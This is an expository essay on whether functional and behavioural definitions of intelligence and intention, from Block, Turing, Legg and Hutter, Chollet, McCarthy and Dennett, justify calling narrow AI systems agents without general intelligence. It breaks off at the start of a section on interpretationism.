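# Functional definitions of intelligence and intention in AI, and whether they justify talk of agency without general intelligence

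## The question and the words it turns on

A functional definition of intelligence or intention identifies the capacity by its role in producing behaviour. It leaves open what the system is made of and whether it feels anything. Such definitions apply to machines as readily as to people, so they are a natural basis for saying that an AI system is intelligent, is an agent, or intends something.

People disagree about whether these definitions justify talk of agency without general intelligence. One side holds that any system that reliably pursues a goal is an agent, however narrow its range. If a program beats every opponent at Go, describing it as having a goal helps people predict its moves, and they can do this without first settling any further question about its mind. The best-known defence of talking this way is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system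 by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires. The other side holds that such talk is a mistake unless the system has a general, human-like mind. Rainer Rehak, a critic of the language people use about AI, ties agency to general intelligence. On this view, the Go program has a goal only in the sense that a river "seeks" the sea. The same disagreement appears in a 2026 dispute over how to describe the misbehaviour of AI agents to the public.

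Part of the quarrel is over facts and part is over words. The words are easier to sort out.

### Functional and behavioural definitions

In *The mind as the software of the brain* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes structural kinds from functional kinds. Water is a structural kind, defined by its chemical composition. A mousetrap is a functional kind, defined by what it does, so it can be made of wood, wire or glue. Block classes intelligence as a functional kind.

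Functionalism is the doctrine that mental states are defined by what causes them and what they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simplified account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, wincing, a belief that the body has been harmed and a wish for the state to end. On this account, any creature with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it has nerve cells or silicon chips.

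A behavioural definition is a restricted kind of functional definition that mentions only a system's inputs and outputs. This makes beliefs hard to define, because what a belief leads a person to do depends on what else the person wants and believes. Someone who believes that it is about to rain will usually take an umbrella, but not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if he enjoys singing in the rain. Functional definitions without this restriction can also mention those other wants and beliefs.

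Computer programs show the difference more clearly. Block describes two multipliers that accept and print decimal numbers. One converts its inputs to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back to decimal. Given 6 and 7, it forms 110 and 111, computes 101010 and prints 42. The other works in decimal throughout and also prints 42. They give the same answer for every pair of numbers, so a behavioural definition has to treat them as the same. Block says they are not computationally equivalent, because they run different procedures. A functional definition can distinguish them if it specifies the intermediate steps.

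Very simple parts have no intermediate steps to specify, at least none that matter to the study of the mind. Block's example is an AND gate, which gives an output only when both its inputs are on. One version uses switches and an electromagnet. Another uses a leashed cat, which strains hard enough to raise a barrier and let a mouse reach some cheese only when it sees two other mice released. Computationally, both are the same gate. Behavioural definitions differ from the rest mainly in treating intelligence like the gate, which is fully defined by its inputs and outputs, rather than like the multiplier, which is not.

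### Intentionality, intention and agency

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The thought that the moon is full has it because the thought is about the moon. An intention is a commitment to bring something about, which guides later planning and action. A woman who intends to catch the 7:40 train sets an alarm, turns down a late dinner the night before and looks for a taxi when her bus doesn't come. Block warns readers not to confuse the two because of their similar spelling, since "intending is only one kind of intentional state", alongside believing and desiring. Evidence that a machine has states about the world is therefore not by itself evidence that it intends anything.

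Something can also have aboutness without being intelligent. Words on a page are about things, though only because people have given them meaning, and the page is not intelligent. Block reports that John McCarthy, the creator of the programming language LISP, credited even thermostats with intentional states, reasoning that they represent and control temperature. To show that intelligence can exist without aboutness, Block imagines particles in a swamp colliding by chance to form an exact duplicate of someone's brain. Connected to suitable inputs and outputs, it could do arithmetic, so it is arguably intelligent. But no information about Rome has ever reached it, so it can hardly be thinking about the Pantheon. Block concludes that intelligence depends on what a system can do from now on, while aboutness depends partly on its causal history. If he is right, a test of present performance can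 show that a system is intelligent without showing whether its states are about anything.

Agency, in its minimal sense, is the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Stricter definitions add conditions, such as being alive, being conscious or having goals of one's own. A narrow system performs well in one or a few domains. General intelligence, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) in machines, is competence across most of the cognitive tasks people can do, though definitions differ on how much breadth they require.

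*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes as a fallacy the view that narrow and general systems lie on one scale, with each success in a narrow domain a step along it. Mitchell repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of this view to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The warning concerns forecasts of general intelligence. It has no bearing on whether a narrow system pursues a goal, because breadth of competence, goal pursuit and consciousness are three different properties.

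Ordinary cases show that breadth, goal pursuit and feeling do not always occur together. A reference service that answers questions on any subject, one at a time, has breadth but pursues no goal. A homing torpedo steers toward a ship, but it can do nothing else and presumably feels nothing. Someone dozing in the sun feels the warmth but, for the moment, pursues no goal. A critic may still hold that the word "agent" should cover only systems that combine these properties, but would need a separate argument for that.

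### A thermostat, a Go program and a language-model agent

The thermostat measures only the temperature of a room and compares it with a setting that a person has chosen. It switches the heating on when the reading falls far enough below the setting, and off when the reading rises far enough above it. A basic model keeps no record of past temperatures and makes no forecasts.

A Go program such as DeepMind's AlphaGo takes in the position of the stones on a board and uses no information from off the board. One trained neural network picks out promising moves, and another estimates the chance of winning from a given position. A search procedure uses both to explore continuations many moves deep and selects one legal move. The program plays that move and waits for the opponent's.

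A language-model agent receives a written instruction, such as to find out why a company's invoice page crashes and fix it. The agent is built around a language model, a network that produces text one piece at a time. Software around the model carries out the commands in that text, which may open files, run programs, search the web or send messages. The software then adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times, with notes saved between steps, until the model produces a final report or the software reaches a limit. The result is a changed program, a filled-in spreadsheet or a set of sent emails. The same model can go from fixing the invoice page to booking travel without retraining, whereas AlphaGo can't even play chess.

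### Purpose, thinking and naming, 1943 to 1976

Attempts to define purpose for machines predate the electronic computer industry. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed a classification of behaviour covering both animals and machines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

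They call behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. They deny that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement does not tend toward any final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism does have such a condition, and they call it intrinsically purposeful.

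Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they look to feedback for precision. In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next. They call behaviour controlled this way teleological. They suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, but then allow for purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast to correct on the way. The two statements are compatible if signals from the goal must arrive at some time, though not necessarily during the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues then grade feedback behaviour by prediction. An amoeba merely follows the source that attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of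 both the stone and the target.

Modern readers may misread "functional" in Rosenblueth and colleagues, who use it for the study of an object's internal organisation and contrast it with their own "behavioristic" method. Their definition of purpose is behavioural in present-day terms, because an observer can test for feedback from outside by moving the target and watching whether the torpedo turns.

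They do not discuss thermostats, but a thermostat fits the definition because the error in temperature controls the heating, even though the thermostat predicts nothing. The language-model agent also fits whenever an error message from a failed repair leads to another attempt. The Go program responds to a changing board and looks ahead, though a won game is a relation in time or space only on a loose reading of that phrase. The definition was meant to separate a torpedo from a clock, and it does. It does much less to separate a thermostat from a system that can repair software, so anyone who wants "agent" to mark that difference needs a criterion beyond feedback.

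Seven years later, Alan Turing treated thinking much as the 1943 paper had treated purpose. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) judged the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. Turing then asks how the interrogator would fare if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

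Turing granted that a machine might think in a way quite unlike a person's and fail his test for that reason, so passing is at most a sufficient condition for thinking. Some objected that a machine without feelings does not really think. Turing replied that, by the same standard, each person could be certain only of his own mind. People avoid this conclusion through a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he saw no reason not to extend it to a machine that could defend its own sonnet line by line under questioning.

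Block's first objection to the test is that judges can be gullible. At a restricted version of the test in Boston in 1991, five of the ten judges thought a variant of ELIZA was human. ELIZA is a simple program that spots key words and returns stock phrases. Better judges would solve that problem, but Block also describes a machine that no judge could catch. Because a typist can produce only finitely many strings of characters in an hour, programmers could in principle list every possible opening remark, write one sensible reply to each, and do the same for every possible response until the hour is covered. The machine would look up whatever the judge had typed and print the stored answer. Block says it would pass the test despite having "the intelligence of a juke-box".

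Block concedes that such a table could never exist, but a definition has to hold for imaginary cases too. He had already argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but contends that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this. Whoever is right about the definition, the example does little to weaken conversation as evidence of intelligence. No real machine can store the table, so one that keeps giving sensible answers under long and varied questioning must be using a method that needs less storage.

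By the 1970s, researchers were using mental words such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL to label parts of their programs. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized these labels as "wishful mnemonics" in the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, he writes that a researcher who names his main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is most likely to mislead himself. McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead, then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it carries out some part of understanding.

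Mitchell finds the same habit in talk about AlphaGo. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that "AlphaGo's goal is to beat the best human players", and its lead researcher, David Silver, described the point in a match at which the program "thought it would win". Mitchell allows that they may have meant this as shorthand, but she objects that such shorthand misleads the public and can unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. AI has since overcome some of the limits she listed in 2021, but her point about names does not depend on them.

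Plain labels are harder to maintain for language models than for McDermott's loop. *AnthroScore* (2024), which introduces a measure of human-like wording in texts, describes a double bind. Metaphors that liken the models to people encourage misconceptions, but the models often perform best when users instruct them as they would a person.

McDermott's advice also leaves out what understanding or having a goal would consist in. We need to know that before we can check whether G0034 carries out part of understanding, or whether AlphaGo's search and its estimate of winning together amount to a goal. A functional definition has to supply the test, because McDermott ruled out the label as evidence.

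## Functional definitions of intelligence, and whether they build in generality

McDermott wanted programmers to show that a routine did some part of understanding before naming it UNDERSTAND. Three definitions published since 2007 are attempts to set a comparable standard for intelligence, and each applies to any system, whatever it is made of. They differ in how many kinds of task a system must handle and whether anything besides its performance counts.

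### Reward summed over every environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) summarized many informal definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed this as an equation. Arguments about AI risk use "intelligence" in much the same way, to mean skill at choosing means to ends.

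In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action that may depend on everything so far. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. A good player who kept seeing two heads would suspect a bias and switch to guessing two. The set-up doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

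The measure itself is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer. For example, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while most random strings of that length have no short description. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

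The list of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

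The weights have a large effect on the ranking. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a high reward at chess but very little elsewhere, and chess is complex enough that its weight is tiny. Legg and Hutter therefore rank it below a crude learner that only keeps statistics on which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and they think this is the right result for a measure of general intelligence. By the same reasoning, AlphaGo ranks near the bottom, possibly below a thermostat. An environment that rewards switching on when cold and off when warm takes far fewer bits to describe than the rules of Go, and every bit saved doubles the weight. A language-model agent can earn some reward in many environments, so it should score well above both, whether or not that makes it general.

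Nobody can check these scores exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Even with a better approximation, V would still count the reward that the environment gives, which may have nothing to do with what the system is pursuing. A program designed to lose at Go as fast as possible scores zero in an environment that rewards wins, even if it is superb at losing.

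### A specialist against a generalist

An example with only three environments shows how generality can affect the score. Their complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns 1.0 in the third environment and nothing in the others scores 1/32, or about 0.031. A mediocre generalist that earns 0.3 in all three scores 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.122, nearly four times as much.

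If only the third environment counts, the specialist still scores 0.031 but the generalist drops to about 0.009. The order also reverses if all three environments count equally, with the specialist averaging 0.333 and the generalist 0.3. The specialist scores higher whenever its one environment has more than 30 per cent of the total weight, and under the original weights that environment has less than 8 per cent.

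The choice of reference computer can also affect how agents rank. On a different machine, the third environment might need only 2 bits and the first might need 5, which would raise the specialist's score to 0.25 and leave the generalist's at 0.122. Legg and Hutter accept this. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the reference machine is simple, but they know of no elegant solution.

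The requirement of generality comes from the list of environments and their weights. The formula's other part, V, is defined for each environment separately. Restricting the sum to board games or to software repair therefore gives a measure of intelligence within that domain, and a narrow system can score highly on it.

Legg and Hutter would not call the result intelligence. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. That is a good reason to require some flexibility, but not to require ability at unrelated tasks such as booking travel. A domain-relative measure can test for this flexibility by including variants of chess.

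### Efficiency in acquiring skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what the system started with, how much practice it had and how far the test departs from the practice. This makes the choice of tasks an explicit part of the definition, and it credits a system for learning efficiently rather than for skill itself. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because nobody is born knowing chess, and the player must have learned it with abilities that would serve elsewhere. The same inference fails for a program, because its developers can produce skill at any task they know in advance, either by building in the knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data.

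Leaving out some detail, each task in the scope contributes:

value of the task × skill reached × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these contributions. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalization difficulty against the shortest program that would solve the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program the system already contains at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, measured on the same scale, so noise and repetition of what it has already absorbed add nothing. Generalization difficulty, in the version the formula uses, is the share of the solution missing from both the system's starting state and the simplest program that fits the practice examples.

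Chollet illustrates the difficulty of generalizing with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" is about as short as possible and fits both points, but it fails on a new point, −0.1, whose label is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right.

The formula gives more efficient systems higher scores. Two systems might both start with priors of 0.2 and reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5. If one needs 0.3 of experience and the other 0.8, their scores are 1.0 and 0.5.

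This definition separates the learner from what it produces. Chollet calls a trained, frozen game program a "skill program" and credits any intelligence to the system that generated it. AlphaGo therefore has skill during a match, but it is the procedure that trained it that could count as intelligent. A thermostat scores zero because its maker supplied the whole solution, leaving nothing to generalize. Language-model agents are harder to score. They can learn an unfamiliar task from instructions and error messages, but a fair score depends on how much of the solution was already in the training data, which outsiders seldom know.

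Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible systems, and regards even human intelligence as specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest known rules of thumb when asked for the longest route. He recommends human tasks as the scope for research on general AI, and grants that valuing one scope over another is subjective. A system could therefore be intelligent over board games alone, but it would have to learn new ones quickly, not just play one well.

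The formula relies on the same uncomputable notion of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, so in practice researchers use substitutes such as Chollet's ARC benchmarks, which consist of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the actions a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment and compares the number with a human baseline. The count omits computation between actions, which can be considerable. A survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by more than a thousandfold.

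*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. The definition may also be too narrow. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. Someone with severe amnesia may gain no lasting skill from practice and still reason well about the problem in front of him. Chollet claims only that the definition is useful for research, and denies that it is the one true definition.

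### Intelligence from the outside

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, want a definition that depends only on a system's inputs and outputs, which this report calls a behavioural definition. They borrow the idea from engineers, who often test a product as a "black box" so that knowledge of its design does not bias them. They argue that philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists have drawn their definitions from people and animals, which are only some of the possible cases. Just as a zoologist's definition of swimming is of little use for studying submarines, "that's not how humans think" is no objection to calling a machine intelligent.

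The argument shows that a definition of intelligence should not require the mechanisms humans use, but the mechanism may still matter, because some ways of producing the right answer might not count as intelligent.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia separate intelligence from several properties that people often bundle with it, including agency. They count even a simple control system as an agent, because it has a goal and makes decisions to reach it. They define intelligence as a combination of knowledge, reasoning and learning. Their equation adds up weighted scores for how closely the system's internal model matches the world, how close its chosen actions bring that model to the goal, and how quickly it chooses them. Three more terms measure how much each of these improves with new data. They conclude that intelligence comes in degrees, and that large language models have some of it.

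Breadth again depends on a choice, in this case which parts of the world the model has to match. If it only has to match the Go board, a Go program does well on planning, but it scores nothing for learning if it no longer changes. Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that such boundaries are fuzzy. For example, a chess system might discover a link between chess and a distant branch of mathematics, and an examiner who missed the link would give it a lower score.

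They also admit that they cannot yet measure the terms in their equation. They score the match between model and world as 1/(1 + the distance between them). That number never reaches zero, so any system with a model of the world gets some credit for knowledge, however wrong the model is. A thermostat that represents the room's temperature would be slightly intelligent, yet Sritriratanarak and Garcia describe comparable sensing and control as mere automation. The definition also depends on a world-model inside the system, which an examiner has to infer from the system's replies or find by looking inside. Block's lookup table shows that an inference from replies alone can be wrong.

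### The lookup table

Block uses his lookup machine to argue against a behavioural definition of intelligence that is stronger than Turing's test. He takes intelligence to be the possession of thought or reason, whereas this definition equates it, at least in conversation, with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He chooses "capacity" so that people who are paralysed, or who are pretending to be stupid, still count as intelligent. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that "sensible" can be defined without circularity.

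Block's machine looks up the whole conversation so far in a table and prints the stored reply. It can reply sensibly to anything a judge types, so by this definition it is intelligent.

Block concludes that "all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers". If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant. Block also holds that an identical table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing is so elementary.

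Block's argument against behaviourism also applies to machines with bodies. An intelligent creature could have eyes that work like film cameras and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such series are possible in a given period, so in principle a table could cover them all and control a robot that acted just as a person would. Block claims only that some kinds of processing are too poor to count as intelligent, not that machines must think as people do. He imagines Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours, and calls it chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

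A table also does very well on the Legg and Hutter measure. Total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the reward remaining after enough steps approaches zero. A finite table of the best actions for all those steps could therefore score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a table would rank above any human, even though the same measure ranks Deep Blue below a crude learner.

A lookup table's score under Sritriratanarak and Garcia's definition depends on how the examiner finds out about its world-model. Suppose a judge gives his name early in the conversation and asks for it later. The table's recorded reply contains the name, so from outside the table appears to have learned it. If the judge infers knowledge and learning from the replies alone, the table gets nearly full marks. He can lower the score if he looks inside, but then the definition no longer depends only on external behaviour.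 Sritriratanarak and Garcia themselves say that a lookup table can have skill at a task without any other intelligence, but nobody could know this from its answers.

### Replies to the lookup table

Legg and Hutter accept the consequence, saying they do not care whether a system succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. This is sensible for anyone concerned with what a machine can do, but it leaves unanswered Block's question of whether the machine has thought or reason.

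Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that the table is obviously stupid. Suppose scientists write a program that models a human mind. Automatic rules for rewriting programs could convert it into a table that gives the same replies, without anyone scripting them. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states cannot dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table has them too.

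But the conversion has to work out the replies in advance, so the thinking may happen then rather than when the table is used. A printed table of logarithms gives correct answers because someone once calculated them, but the book does no calculating. Even if McDermott is right about the table, he defends it as the possible equivalent of a clever program, which is a fact about its computation, so his reply does not support a definition based only on inputs and outputs.

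Others object that the table could never exist. Block himself roughly estimates that an hour's test would need 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott estimates that a judge limited to 500 characters and mostly common words could still type about 10^367 different things in a single turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10^185 cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus. McDermott argues that programming tricks, such as storing the judge's name in a memory slot instead of writing a separate branch for every name, would not shrink the table much, and that anything that did would amount to real research in AI.

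The objection that a lookup table would be too large does not save the behavioural definition, because the definition has to hold for imaginary machines too. The objection also fails in small domains, where lookup tables are easy to build. A noughts-and-crosses board has nine squares, each empty or marked with a nought or a cross, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, arrangements. A table that stores a best move for each one plays perfectly, and a behavioural definition restricted to this game cannot distinguish it from a program that works out its moves. Go has 361 points and about 10^172 arrangements, so a strong Go program cannot be looking up every position. The narrower the domain, the less we can infer from good performance about how a system produces it.

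A better way to exclude the table is to define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. On Chollet's definition, a complete table scores zero because its makers supplied the whole solution and left it nothing to learn. Requiring speed would not exclude the table, since in principle it might answer at once. Using little computing power is not obviously part of intelligence either. As Legg and Hutter observe, nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

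Block considered a related amendment, which requires a system to reply sensibly without letting its search for answers grow exponentially with the length of the task. He objected that some version of his machine might pass if the system only has to postpone this growth, and that human beings might fail if it has to avoid the growth altogether. He also pointed out that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his main claim, that internal processing matters.

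The first objection does not apply to Chollet's measure, which concerns how much information a system needs and sets no limit on search. The second applies in a slightly different form, because two systems with identical behaviour can get different scores if one learned its skill and the other had it from the start. His definition is still functional, since it makes no difference whether neurons or silicon chips do the learning, but it is not behavioural. Anyone who applies it to a narrow program has to find out how the program acquired its skill as well as how well it plays.

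## Ascribing beliefs and goals because they predict behaviour

Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict much of what it does by treating it as a rational agent that has them. Unlike Chollet's measure of intelligence, this behavioural definition can be applied without knowing the system's history or internal workings. It sets no requirement for how many kinds of task the system can handle.

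### Three ways to predict what something will do

An observer who takes the intentional stance first decides to treat a system as rational. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants, given those beliefs.

Dennett gives rules for deciding which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. The observer credits the system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, we assume he knows it is loaded, and we would need a remarkable explanation to think otherwise. Attributing a false belief also requires an explanation of how it arose, and most of that explanation consists of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool is still right that he is in a bar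 and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the observer starts with the obvious ones, such as survival, food and comfort. The observer assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers that estimate when the system falls short.

Dennett contrasts this with two other strategies. In the physical stance, people predict what a thing will do from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the design stance, they assume that a thing will do what its makers built it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if the clock isn't working as designed, for example when it is full of liquid helium, and people then have to use physics to predict what it will do.

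Nobody can predict a strong Go program's next move by following the electrons, and even an engineer with the complete code can't work it out from millions of network weights. He could run the program, but he would then be observing the move rather than predicting it. An opponent does better by assuming that the program wants to win and can see the whole board, because this rules out most legal moves. Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen moves are worth considering in a typical chess position. A beginner can't narrow the choice that far, but he can still predict that the program will beat him.

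### McCarthy's thermostat

McCarthy (1979), writing as a programmer, reached a similar view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

McCarthy's simplest example is an ordinary thermostat. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal (that the room should be OK). He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. He also denies that it understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the thermostat.

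McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he ascribes them partly to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. He does find a modest benefit in being able to describe all thermostats with the same three beliefs and one goal, even though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms.

Ascribing beliefs to a machine can help people diagnose faults. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Both were sensible things to check, but neither thermostat was mistaken. A stuck valve had kept the hot water flowing. McCarthy expected talk of beliefs to help more with complicated systems. If a shared computer refuses to run someone's program, it may "believe" that he has used up his quota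 or has only just had a turn, and an engineer can often test these guesses without knowing much about the code.

McCarthy listed criteria for choosing which beliefs to ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should be reasonably consistent, change sensibly as new information comes in, and lead to actions that would achieve the machine's goals. There should also be no more of them than are needed to account for its behaviour, so a stone, which does nothing, gets none.

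McCarthy also ascribed mental qualities one at a time, rather than treating mind as a single concept, because the machines he knew had only a few of these qualities, and different machines had different ones. He declined to answer objections that a machine has no mental qualities "unless it also does X". Someone who says that AlphaGo can't have a goal because it can't hold a conversation is making this kind of objection. McCarthy's refusal to answer doesn't refute it, but under his method, the critic has to explain why conversation should matter to whether a program is trying to win at Go.

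### Whether the stance is too cheap

Dennett's definition seems to count almost anything as a believer. He gives the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would not move, and the lectern doesn't, so the definition seems to make it a believer.

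Dennett replies that we learn nothing from the prediction, because we already knew that the lectern would stay put and made up beliefs and desires to match. But with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance often gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of getting.

This reply makes it sound as though whether something has beliefs depends on our ignorance. An engineer can predict a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that brilliant Martians might predict us the same way. They could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and know the closing prices days ahead. From their point of view, we might then have no beliefs. Dennett answers that using the stance is optional, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he telephones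 an order for 500 General Motors shares. But they would miss something real if they didn't also see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes "something real" more precise. A picture might have 900 dots in ten rows, with each row alternating between ten black dots and ten white, starting with black. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule takes far fewer, even if a few dots are the wrong colour and have to be listed as exceptions. As the number of wrong dots grows, the list of exceptions shrinks the saving until none is left. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, even if nobody has discovered that description yet.

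Dennett then applies the idea to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough arrangement of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so it could play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that such a machine would need about 10^13 cells. An observer could predict its next move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method sometimes fails, because the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck it, but it takes far less work. The observer can still find a chess player in the grid even though the grid's physics is fully known.

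Length of description also helps distinguish a Go program from a river that "seeks" the sea. "Water runs downhill" is as short as any account of the river's goal, and it predicts more, including the rivers that end in inland basins and never reach the sea. Nobody has a comparably short account of a strong Go program's moves that leaves out winning. The thermostat falls in between. The rule "on below 19 degrees, off above 21" is about as brief as a description using three beliefs and a goal, so ascribing beliefs to it adds very little. Bayesian versions of the stance turn this comparison into a calculation.

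*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a related condition, which it calls unity. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these. The cases are alike in that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. An ordinary thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does.

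Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, though a degenerate case. Its states mean very little, because the same device with a different sensor could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He imagines giving it eyes that can recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs its inner workings would fit, and eventually Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it heats. He sees no single moment at which belief begins. The improved thermostat's only purpose is still to heat a room, so on Dennett's account a system can have rich beliefs and a single narrow goal.

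Defining belief by predictive success raises difficulties. Two observers might ascribe different beliefs to the same woman and predict her equally well overall, yet disagree about whether she will order the steak or the lobster. Each treats his own failed predictions as noise. Dennett accepts that there may be no further fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. Block's lookup table is a harder case. Its replies are as easy to predict from the intentional stance as a person's, so the definition makes it a believer. Dennett does expect real believers to work differently. Even a modest increase in what a system has to cope with tends to multiply its internal complexity, so he infers that brains must have some compact and extendable way of representing things. But this is a prediction about how believers are built, and it does not change the definition.

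### Good-enough prediction and quasi-beliefs

Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's 2025 version, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well" (quoted in Smolin and Wilder, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, 2026).

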